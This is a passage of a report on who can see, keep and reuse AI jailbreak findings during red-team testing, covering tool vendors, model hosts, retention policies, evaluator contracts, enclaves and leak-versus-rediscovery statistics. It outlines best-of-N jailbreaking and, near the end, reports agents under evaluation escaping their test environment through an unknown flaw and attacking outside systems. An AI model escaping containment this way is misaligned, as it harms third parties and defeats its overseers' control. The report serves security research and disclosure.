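Testers can avoid these outside parties by hosting a tool themselves. *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) describes a tool from the security company SpecterOps that lets a single local model serve as target, attacker and judge. It stores prompts, responses and verdicts in a database that the tester installs along with the tool. It also works with cloud models, but a tester who uses one as the judge exposes the findings to that model's host.

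Who could see a finding depends on which model filled each role, who hosted it, and where the software kept its records, so knowing which tool a tester used isn't enough.

### Counting the parties in one test

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude, which it rents directly from Anthropic. Its security team uses Promptfoo and finds a prompt that gets the chatbot to help with fraud. How many organisations can see the successful attack depends on how the team set up the test.

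| Set-up | Who can see the successful attack |
|---|---|
| Promptfoo generates and grades | The bank, Anthropic, Promptfoo and its parent company OpenAI, and possibly Promptfoo's suppliers |
| The bank uses its own OpenAI key and avoids hosted features | The bank, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The bank runs the generator and grader locally | The bank and Anthropic |
| The bank also runs the target model itself, on its own machines | The bank |

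The first row has no exact total because Promptfoo uses its own suppliers. Promptfoo's privacy notice (2026) lists AI platform and cloud storage vendors among the companies that may receive personal information. The notice doesn't show that any of them handles attack prompts, but the bank would have to ask before it could rule that out.

In the second row, the bank could use Anthropic's models for generation and grading instead of OpenAI's. That would reduce the number of organisations to two, because Anthropic hosts the target and so already sees the attack. But Anthropic might treat the attack generation as misuse and disable the account, so the bank would be wise to agree the test with Anthropic beforehand.

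Anthropic appears in the first three rows because an attack has to reach the model to work. Local tools and firewalls don't change this. The only way to remove the host is to run the target's weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), and Anthropic doesn't release Claude's. The bank could test a model with downloadable weights, but it would learn little about its own chatbot unless it also switched the chatbot to that model. If it ran those weights on rented servers, the servers' owner might still have technical access.

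The host may be a different company from the model's developer. When a customer rents Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs while Microsoft handles sign-in, usage and billing, according to Microsoft's documentation. For models that Microsoft hosts itself, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* stated in 2024 that the company doesn't share prompts and outputs with the model's provider. Fewer parties see the finding in that arrangement, but the developer isn't one of them, so the bank would have to report the jailbreak to get it fixed.

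Some hosts promise not to keep what they process. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it doesn't retain eligible customers' prompts or responses after a request, or let staff review them. Such a promise greatly shortens the exposure, but the host's servers still have to process the attack to answer it.

The table also leaves out services that are part of the chatbot rather than the test. If the bank uses an outside logging service to record customers' conversations, that service will also record the test attacks unless the bank keeps them separate. In the third set-up, an outside party would then have a record of a test that the security team believed was as private as possible.

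Generating attacks locally is more private but may make the tests weaker. Promptfoo warns that the quality of local generation depends heavily on the model and is low for most models. The company has an interest in recommending its own service, but the warning is plausible because a tester may not have a local model as capable as the best hosted ones. The choice is difficult for a team looking for a universal jailbreak, which has the most to lose from exposure and also the most need for a strong attack generator. Such a team could use hosted tools for routine tests and switch to local ones when it starts to develop a promising attack.

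### When a competitor owns the testing tool

In the bank's first set-up, Promptfoo, a subsidiary of OpenAI, receives a working jailbreak of a model made by one of OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that use AI agents. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI.

OpenAI could use such findings well, for example to check whether the same attack works on its own models. But it could also gain commercially from knowing a competitor's weaknesses before the competitor does. This concern is based on access and incentives, not on any known case of misuse.

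When both companies announced the deal, OpenAI said it would continue to build the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source, keep serving its customers and support "a diverse range of providers and models". These promises should reassure a tester who feared Promptfoo would stop working with Claude or Gemini, but they don't cover who at OpenAI may read the results of tests on those models.

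Promptfoo's published terms partly establish who can see a finding while it is being made. The technical documentation specifies what data each hosted feature receives, and the *Security Policy* treats sending anything more as a reportable fault. Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* classes unauthorised exposure of data between customer accounts as critical, so one customer should not be able to read another's findings. That policy covers flaws in Promptfoo's own software and cloud service, not jailbreaks that customers find in other companies' models.

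The privacy notice, which Promptfoo updated four days after the announcement, offers findings only limited protection. It says that the company does not sell data to outside parties or trade it with them, but it allows Promptfoo to disclose personal information to others in its corporate group, which now includes OpenAI. The notice covers personal information, which jailbreak prompts often don't contain. It also doesn't apply to data that Promptfoo processes for business customers, who are told to set their own instructions.

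A large customer may therefore have a contract that prevents OpenAI's model teams from seeing its findings. Someone who uses the free version at work has less assurance. *Configuring Inference* applies Promptfoo's privacy policy to open-source use, yet the privacy notice excludes people who represent businesses. The notice also describes sending red-team prompts to Promptfoo's servers as opt-in, whereas *Data Handling and Privacy* describes it as the default for testers without a key.

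These public documents don't establish whether OpenAI employees who train or sell models can read attacks on competitors' models, or whether Promptfoo keeps those attacks separate from the rest of OpenAI. They also don't require anyone at OpenAI who notices a serious jailbreak of Claude to tell Anthropic. A short public commitment on each point would do more to settle the concern than the general assurances that accompanied the sale.

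OpenAI has also started selling a managed red-teaming service to large companies. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells customers to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. A company with a chatbot built on Claude owns the chatbot but not the model inside it, and the rule doesn't make clear whether owning the chatbot is enough to submit it.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo changed more for testers who used the hosted service, because their findings had previously gone to an independent company. OpenAI was already processing the attacks and answers of testers who used their own OpenAI key. If the bank moved from Promptfoo's servers to its own OpenAI key, different terms would protect the finding, but OpenAI would still have it. To keep the finding from OpenAI, the bank would have to use a different provider to generate attacks and grade answers, or do both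 itself.

Cloud companies can have a similar conflict of interest when they host or grade models that compete with their own. The bank can inspect Promptfoo's published code to see what the software sends from the bank's machines, but it can't use that code to check who reads the data on Promptfoo's servers.

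## What each party may keep and reuse

After a provider's servers process a working jailbreak, the provider might delete it at once, store it, let staff read it, or use it to build something. Its terms can allow some of these and forbid others. Retention, which means storing prompts and outputs after answering a request, matters most because the provider can't later review or reuse what it has deleted.

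A promise about one kind of reuse does not cover the others. A developer may train a model on a finding, improve a classifier with it, or keep it as a test for future models. A tool vendor may add it to a library of attacks, and a security company may sell it to subscribers.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers could once use every Claude model under zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider discards prompts and outputs after processing a request. Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models in June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards and is for approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to each later Fable and Mythos release,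 up to version 5.2 of November 2026. All other Claude models keep their previous terms.

Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of minor changes to the same prompt until one gets an answer. If each version independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A system that checks each request separately and then discards it can't detect that the 300 are related.

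By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the material after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for flagged material at two years. A red-team test consists largely of requests that look harmful, so its conversations are more likely than an ordinary customer's to be read by a reviewer and kept for more than 30 days.

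Anthropic holds the stored traffic of customers who buy from it directly, while Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds that of Amazon Bedrock customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what a classifier flags, and doesn't share the stored traffic with the model's developer. If a tester finds a jailbreak through Bedrock, Anthropic may therefore be unable to search the record of it, which limits how much the rule helps Anthropic discover new attacks.

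For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS therefore stores much less, but it doesn't keep any jailbreak that the classifier misses. If a customer's account is set to zero retention and they call a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request and returns an error, so they can't give up zero retention by accident.

The rule prevented at least one independent test of an Anthropic model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions to retention. A red team that wants to reuse its attacks in later tests has the same problem, because it can't test the model without sending it those attacks.

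In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a compromise in which customers can keep the 30-day record in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the record and alert the customer, whose staff investigate with no need for review by Anthropic employees. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention. AWS plans to end that interim arrangement on Bedrock on December 31, 2026.

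### OpenAI's zero data retention and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI still offers zero retention on its strongest models, but not by default. The terms for its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, allow OpenAI to log prompts and responses for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company needs to protect its services or other people. Customers have to apply for an exemption from this logging.

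OpenAI's zero-retention exemption doesn't cover its evaluation, file-upload and batch-processing services. A tester who uses one of them may leave attacks and results on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them, even if the account has zero retention switched on. Encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt may also stay on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours.

Private Safety Processing (PSP), which OpenAI previewed on August 19, 2026, adds monitoring across requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told Axios that it should catch, for example, a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (quoted in Channel Insider, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, 2026).

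Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, describes how PSP works for customers with zero retention. When a safety classifier or sampling rule selects an exchange, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy. If automated analysis of related exchanges finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it.

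OpenAI promises that its staff won't have access to the content even when the system flags it, though customers can choose to share it to appeal a decision or support an investigation. The announcement makes one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company must report by law. PSP therefore reduces what OpenAI holds but leaves the customer with an encrypted archive that may contain its own red team's jailbreaks.

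*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's systems may be able to read data that its employees can't, since software has to unlock the data to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how its new scheme would do this, though OpenAI has since published a technical paper on PSP. The distinction still matters to a tester, because a promise that employees can't see the data depends on who controls the software and who can change it.

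OpenAI's terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, with advance written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then store content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Under a milder option, OpenAI stores the customer's content encrypted on its servers, with no human review unless the law requires it. A red team that spends weeks asking for help with weapons could easily appear to be engaged in severe risk activity, so it should tell OpenAI about the test beforehand.

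### Consumer and business accounts

Most of these protections are for businesses. OpenAI's zero retention doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, according to Channel Insider. Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for personal Claude users, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

When a consumer deletes a Claude conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If the user has agreed to let Anthropic use their chats to improve Claude, the company may keep a de-identified version for up to five years. De-identification hides who the user is, but any jailbreak in the chat remains readable and usable. If a classifier flags a consumer's chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

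| Account | Who stores prompts and answers | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal account | Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Claude Fable 5, business account with Anthropic | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, default terms | OpenAI | Up to 30 days for abuse logs; some features store until deletion |
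| OpenAI API with zero retention | No one at OpenAI, for eligible features | None after the request |
| OpenAI API with zero retention and PSP | The customer, for selected exchanges | 30 days |

A researcher who tests from a personal account has the least control over what happens to a finding. Many independent researchers have only personal accounts, since providers offer zero data retention only to approved or eligible organisations.

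### What a store of traffic is worth to each side

Stored traffic lets a developer find attacks that nobody reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, describes stolen accounts as the better-grounded case for retention. Anthropic had seen intruders use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer, and had caught several of them only by looking across requests. This is good evidence that retention helps detect misuse, but weaker evidence that it helps fix jailbreaks. Anthropic worked from the report by Amazon's researchers when it built the best-documented fix, the June filter for Fable 5.

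The same store would be valuable to a thief. In the best-of-N example, the log contains about three successful prompts among the 300, and the answers show which ones they are. A thief would save little effort by copying these. The loss would be far greater if the log held a universal jailbreak that had taken a specialist team months to develop.

A record can also lose value as it ages. Anthropic had its June filter ready in less than three weeks, so a stored prompt that relied on the reported technique would have lost most of its value against Fable 5 before a 30-day log expired. But an unnoticed jailbreak keeps its full value for all 30 days.

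If customers store their own records, a thief who wanted all of them would have to break into many separate systems, though some of those systems will be less secure than a large developer's. The developer also learns less. If OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, it can restrict the account but can't build a filter against the technique unless the customer shares the prompt. Strict privacy for testers therefore makes it more important that they report the jailbreaks they find.

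### Whether a promise not to train keeps a jailbreak secret

OpenAI hasn't trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opted in. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. A tester can't safely infer from such a promise that the provider hasn't learned the jailbreak, because that inference depends on several assumptions that are often false.

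A provider's promise not to train on conversations may not cover the tester's account. Consumer settings may allow training, and a tester can opt in without thinking of the consequences for a finding. Pressing a feedback button alone may change the terms. An older Anthropic page, *Data input controls and audit*, treated reporting a conversation to the company as permission to train on it.

It also assumes that "training" means training any model. A forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, reproduces Anthropic's promise not to use the retained traffic "to train new Claude models, or for any non-safety-related purpose". This seems to let Anthropic train a classifier that blocks jailbreaks on a customer's attack, because the classifier is not a new Claude model in the usual sense and improving it is a safety purpose. As of October 2025,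 Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* explicitly allowed it to use consumers' flagged chats for "training models for use by our Safeguards team".

Finally, a provider can learn a jailbreak without changing a model's weights, though the inference assumes it can learn only by training. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can understand the method and describe it to a colleague. Engineers can write a rule against it or, as OpenAI does, add the prompt to the tests they run on the next model.

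A provider may store a jailbreak for 30 days and then delete it without any person or system recognising it, so a tester who wants the flaw fixed can't assume that the provider has noticed it. Zero retention best protects a tester who wants to keep the attack secret, provided that the tester uses only eligible features and the provider's monitoring doesn't pass on the content.

Some testers who want safer models still have a good reason for such secrecy. If a developer trains a classifier on an evaluator's prompts, the model may pass the same test next time without being any harder to break with new attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* policy addresses a similar risk. The foundation requires zero retention agreements from every provider it tests, but still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", so it monitors the gap between scores on its public and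 semi-private questions and releases a new version of the test about once a year. A jailbreak evaluator could likewise withhold some attacks and compare their success rate with that of attacks the developer has seen.

### Attack libraries and jailbreak feeds

Companies that collect attacks reuse them as part of their business. Gray Swan trained Shade partly on techniques from its Arena, where people compete to break AI models, so a technique that a participant used against one model can be reused in an automated attack on another. This helps developers test against what attackers actually do, and a finding can stay in use after the competition ends.

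A participant who later regrets a submission may be unable to withdraw it. A company can delete a prompt from a library, but deletion doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the prompt. Similarly, under Anthropic's consumer terms, chats remain part of any model the company has already trained on them. A contract that requires deletion when it ends should therefore specify whether the vendor may train on the material before then.

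Mozilla's 0DIN buys jailbreaks from researchers and sells threat intelligence to companies. A threat intelligence feed can warn a business that its chatbot is vulnerable before the model's developer has fixed the flaw. But every subscriber that receives a working prompt could leak it. A description of the attack would be safer to distribute, though it may not be precise enough to build a filter. The terms of a feed therefore need to specify which parts of a finding subscribers receive, whether the affected developer gets them first, and what subscribers must delete when they leave.

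Bounty platforms have a similar opportunity, since they handle reports for many developers and sell their own software. A clause that only forbids a platform from publishing reports would still let it train a product on them. To prevent this, a researcher or developer needs a clause that explicitly covers training and anything the platform derives from the reports.

### Contracts with evaluators and suppliers

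*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give evaluators access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see. It adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a contract keeps a dangerous prompt secret or merely hides an embarrassing result.

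The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, wants evaluators' access limited to "the minimum information necessary", and expects them to sign confidentiality agreements, control access and follow strict rules for handling data. Yet its guidance for adversarial testing suggests giving testers documentation of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste time finding them again. A contracted tester may therefore start with other people's findings and add new ones. A confidentiality agreement gives the developer a claim against a tester who passes on these findings, but it doesn't stop an intruder from stealing them from the tester's computers.

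These agreements protect the developer's secrets from the evaluator, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation's agreements protect the evaluator's questions from the developer. A jailbreak evaluator often needs both kinds of protection, because it may receive confidential details of the safeguards and send back attacks that it wants to reuse.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors get deep access, with stricter handling for the most sensitive material. A few members of an audit team could read it at the developer's offices under a restrictive NDA, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full one. On-site reading greatly reduces the number of copies, but an auditor can still remember a method. A summary may leave out the detail that would have changed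 the auditor's conclusion.

A court can overrule a deletion clause, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had erased, for a copyright suit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. A deletion clause also binds only the parties that signed it or accepted the same duty in their own contracts.

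Lists of subcontractors help a tester identify those other parties. OpenAI's data terms, for instance, disclose that it uses a service from the internet company Cloudflare to decrypt requests on its US and European regional addresses. But a list doesn't show what each supplier's staff can access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic's contracts had not prevented the access, but it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

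### Secure enclaves

Hardware can enforce some of the promises made in a contract. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while a program uses it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the server's operator can't read the data even with full administrative control.

In principle, an enclave could run a red-team test without either side seeing the other's secrets. The developer and the evaluator would first agree on the test program. The hardware would then produce a signed statement identifying the program it was running, a step called remote attestation. Once both sides had checked the statement, the developer would send its encrypted model and the evaluator would send its encrypted attacks. The program would run the attacks, grade the answers and release only an agreed result, such as the success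 rate.

This would stop the developer from copying the attacks and the evaluator from copying the model's weights, but the released result could still be harmful. If the program reported a score for every prompt, the evaluator would learn which attacks worked, and if it also released the answers, any dangerous instructions in them would leave the enclave too. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware and check the program again after each update. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw the boundaries of trust.

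Information can also leak outside an enclave, through request timing, payments and metadata. OpenPCC, a proposed standard for confidential AI computing presented by the Cloud Security Alliance, includes separate protection against these leaks. They wouldn't normally reveal a jailbreak prompt, but they could reveal who was testing a model and how heavily.

An enclave is best suited to measuring how often known attacks work. It is less useful for repairing the vulnerabilities they expose, because a developer who learns only that 3% of hidden attacks succeeded doesn't know what to fix. To get a vulnerability fixed, the evaluator has to take at least one successful attack out of the enclave and give it to the developer.

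## Leaks and independent rediscovery

A secret finding can stop being secret in two ways. In a leak, it reaches someone who wasn't authorized to have it, for example when an employee sells it or an intruder copies it. In independent rediscovery, a second party finds the same flaw without learning of it from the first.

Leaks and independent rediscovery need different remedies. To prevent leaks, whoever controls the finding can share it with fewer people, show each of them less of it, and record who opens it. These steps don't make rediscovery less likely, because someone who finds the flaw independently doesn't need access to the original finding. The main defence against rediscovery is to fix the flaw before someone else finds and uses it, and a quick fix also limits the damage from a leak.

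### A simple model of secrecy

Suppose *n* parties hold a finding. Party *i* leaks it at a constant rate λᵢ per month, and outsiders rediscover it at a constant rate ρ. If these events are independent of each other, their rates add up, and the chance that the finding is still secret after *t* months is

S(t) = exp(−(Σλᵢ + ρ)t)

where Σλᵢ is the sum of the parties' leak rates. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measured. Each party leaks at 0.5% a month, and the developer needs three months to fix the flaw. With eight parties and a rediscovery rate of 1% a month, the exponent is −(0.04 + 0.01) × 3 = −0.15, which gives a 0.86 chance of secrecy.

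| Set-up | S if ρ is 1% a month | S if ρ is 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 parties, fix after 3 months | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 2 parties, fix after 3 months | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 8 parties, fix after 1.5 months | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Removing six parties cuts the chance of losing the secret from 14% to 6% when rediscovery is rare, but only from 34% to 28% when it is common. Even if no party leaked, a rediscovery rate of 10% would leave a 26% chance of losing the secret within three months. Halving the repair time works nearly as well as removing six parties when rediscovery is rare, and much better when it is common.

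The formula can overstate the risk because leaks are often correlated. If all eight parties store their logs with the same cloud company, one break-in there exposes every copy, but adding up eight separate rates counts that risk eight times. The formula can understate the risk when a party passes the finding to subcontractors that nobody has counted. Parties also differ, so removing one careless company can help more than removing several careful ones.

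The rates also change over time, especially when a patch appears. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) points out that language models make it easier to create an exploit from a patch or an announcement. A fix for ordinary software can therefore reveal the flaw while many users are still unprotected, but the developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak without publishing the change.

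Finally, S(t) counts every loss of secrecy as equally bad, although rediscovery by a researcher who reports the vulnerability does little harm and a leak to a spy agency may do a great deal.

### Leaks in software security

The largest recent case is a suspected leak from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can prepare protection for their customers. In 2025 these details included a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which a researcher had demonstrated at a hacking contest in May. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, MAPP members received notices on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and attacks on SharePoint servers began as early as July 7. Microsoft released a patch on July 8,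 as ProPublica reported, but the attackers could bypass it. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the attackers compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile.

Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro, thought someone in MAPP had most likely used the information to write the exploits. In remarks quoted on Slashdot, he asked how else the attackers could have known how to bypass a patch that came out only the next day. The timing is strong circumstantial evidence of a leak, but it doesn't rule out rediscovery. Anyone who followed the contest had known since May that SharePoint could be broken, and a skilled team might have found a variant that the patch missed.

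Microsoft investigated and then tightened the programme. *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company limited access for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China. These members now get a general written description instead of working exploit code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Microsoft thus kept them in the programme but gave them less dangerous information. It already knew that members could break their confidentiality agreements, because it had expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for leaking MAPP data.

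In 2022, an employee who assessed incoming reports at the bug bounty platform HackerOne leaked some of them. The employee had access to the reports from April 4 to June 23 and sent copies to the affected companies under another name to claim the bounties. The Stack reports that the employee contacted seven customers. According to The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022), the employee collected a handful of bounties. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022) notes that HackerOne does not believe anyone used the stolen reports in an attack.

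The theft at first looked like rediscovery, because researchers on bounty platforms often report the same flaw independently. It came to light only because one customer doubted that the duplicate report was an independent discovery. HackerOne then identified the likely culprit, an employee, within 11 hours and cut off the employee's access within a day. A platform that could not check who had opened a report would have had trouble distinguishing theft from rediscovery.

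Reducing access would not have been a simple remedy either. When a commenter criticised HackerOne for giving so many employees access to its database, co-founder Alex Rice replied that this employee had needed the data for everyday work. A grader in a red-team test also needs such data for everyday work.

In the third case, an outsider stole information about flaws from the company that was fixing them. On September 4, 2015, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that someone had broken into Bugzilla, its system for tracking software flaws (Mozilla, 2015). The intruder had the password of a user with special access, who had apparently reused it on another website that was breached. The intrusion began by September 2014, and perhaps a year earlier.

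Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) reports that the intruder opened 185 non-public entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these in the released version of Firefox by the time the intruder saw them. Of the other ten, two stayed unfixed for less than a week, five for up to 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla knows of only one that was used in an attack, which collected private data from visitors to a news site in Russia.

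Fast repairs made about four-fifths of the severe vulnerabilities nearly useless to the thief. To prevent further leaks, Mozilla required two-factor login for users with access to sensitive entries, reduced the number of these users, and limited what each could see.

### Breaches involving AI companies and their suppliers

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking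 its bug bounty rules. Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards.

If Anthropic's account is right, the intruders did not reach the 30-day record of prompts and answers, where a stored jailbreak would most likely be. Internal messages can still be sensitive because employees fixing a jailbreak have to discuss it, and a company may protect its chat and office software less well than its logs.

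The contractors who misused an API key in April 2026 gained access to Anthropic's models, but the reports describe no theft of jailbreaks. Both cases still began with a supplier or its software, and neither supplier would have appeared in a list of the companies that took part in a particular red-team test.

A model under test can also be the intruder. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment. The agents then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and the evaluation organisation METR confirmed the events, and similar reports about models from Anthropic and Meta have followed. An evaluator that keeps its best attacks on a connected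 server therefore has to protect them from the models it tests as well as from people.

### How often people find the same software flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) is the largest public study of rediscovery. It found that 12.7% of 2,679 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, had at least two independent reporters. The rate varied widely between products.

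| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

An earlier version of the paper reported rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. The researchers had relied on labels in Chrome's database that also marked as duplicates any repeated reports by the same person or by Google's automated testing tool. They removed these reports after checking the records by hand.

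The corrected figures probably still understate rediscovery. People rarely report a flaw after a patch is out, and criminals don't report flaws. Some projects also don't record the second finder. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. Less severe flaws seem to be rediscovered more often. At the bounty company Bugcrowd, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe class and 28.1% for the next one down.

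Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, reached a much lower figure. They used data on more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group that they call BUSBY. Each exploit used a zero-day vulnerability, meaning one with no public fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of BUSBY's vulnerabilities, and in a typical 90-day period, 0.87%. Over the full 14 years, the overlap was 40%.

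The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws that anyone might report to a vendor, while Ablon and Bogart looked at flaws that specialists had turned into working exploits and kept. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different techniques from people who publish. Herr and colleagues accept that the questions differ but reject Ablon and Bogart's low rate, noting that accurate dates existed for only about 127 of the exploits and that outsiders cannot check the data.

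Hanno Böck makes a more basic objection on the blog hboeck. The researchers could not know how many of BUSBY's vulnerabilities others had discovered without seeing every other group's secret findings. They could count only discoveries that became public, so a rival government that found the same flaw and kept it secret would not appear in the data. The RAND figure is therefore better read as a lower bound.

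If a share *p* of flaws is rediscovered within *t* months, the monthly rate for the formula is ρ = −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*. RAND's yearly figure gives about 0.5% a month. Chrome's three-month rate of 9.5% gives 3.3%, and Android's rate of 20.2% gives 7.5%. In the example with eight parties, whose combined leak rate is 4% a month, leaks would be a larger danger than rediscovery on RAND's figure but a smaller one on Android's.

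However, a constant rate does not fit these data well. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. For Chrome, the rate was about 7% in the first month and 1.4% a month over the next two. Part of this drop may come from patches, after which a second report is less likely. Another likely reason is that several people find the easy flaws quickly. A flaw that nobody else has reported after a month is probably harder to find, so its risk of later rediscovery is lower than average.

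### Whether AI has raised the rate

All of these figures predate AI systems that can search code for flaws. Maintainers of large open-source projects now report many more duplicates. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by the spring of 2026. He said that most of the reports were correct, and that two people now found the same bug on a daily basis, which had never happened before. In May, Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, had made the same complaint and blamed researchers using similar AI tools.

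Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat saw several groups using language models find the same issue before its agreed publication date. In reply, Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. The invalid reports seem to be invalid "in their own ways", which suggests that the tools report the same bugs because those bugs are real. Some people on the mailing list concluded that any flaw found by a language model should count as already public.

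Bagnall's figure of a third is much higher than the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but the comparison is loose because Bagnall's figure is one developer's impression and is not limited to severe flaws. There is also no earlier rate for Samba to compare it with.

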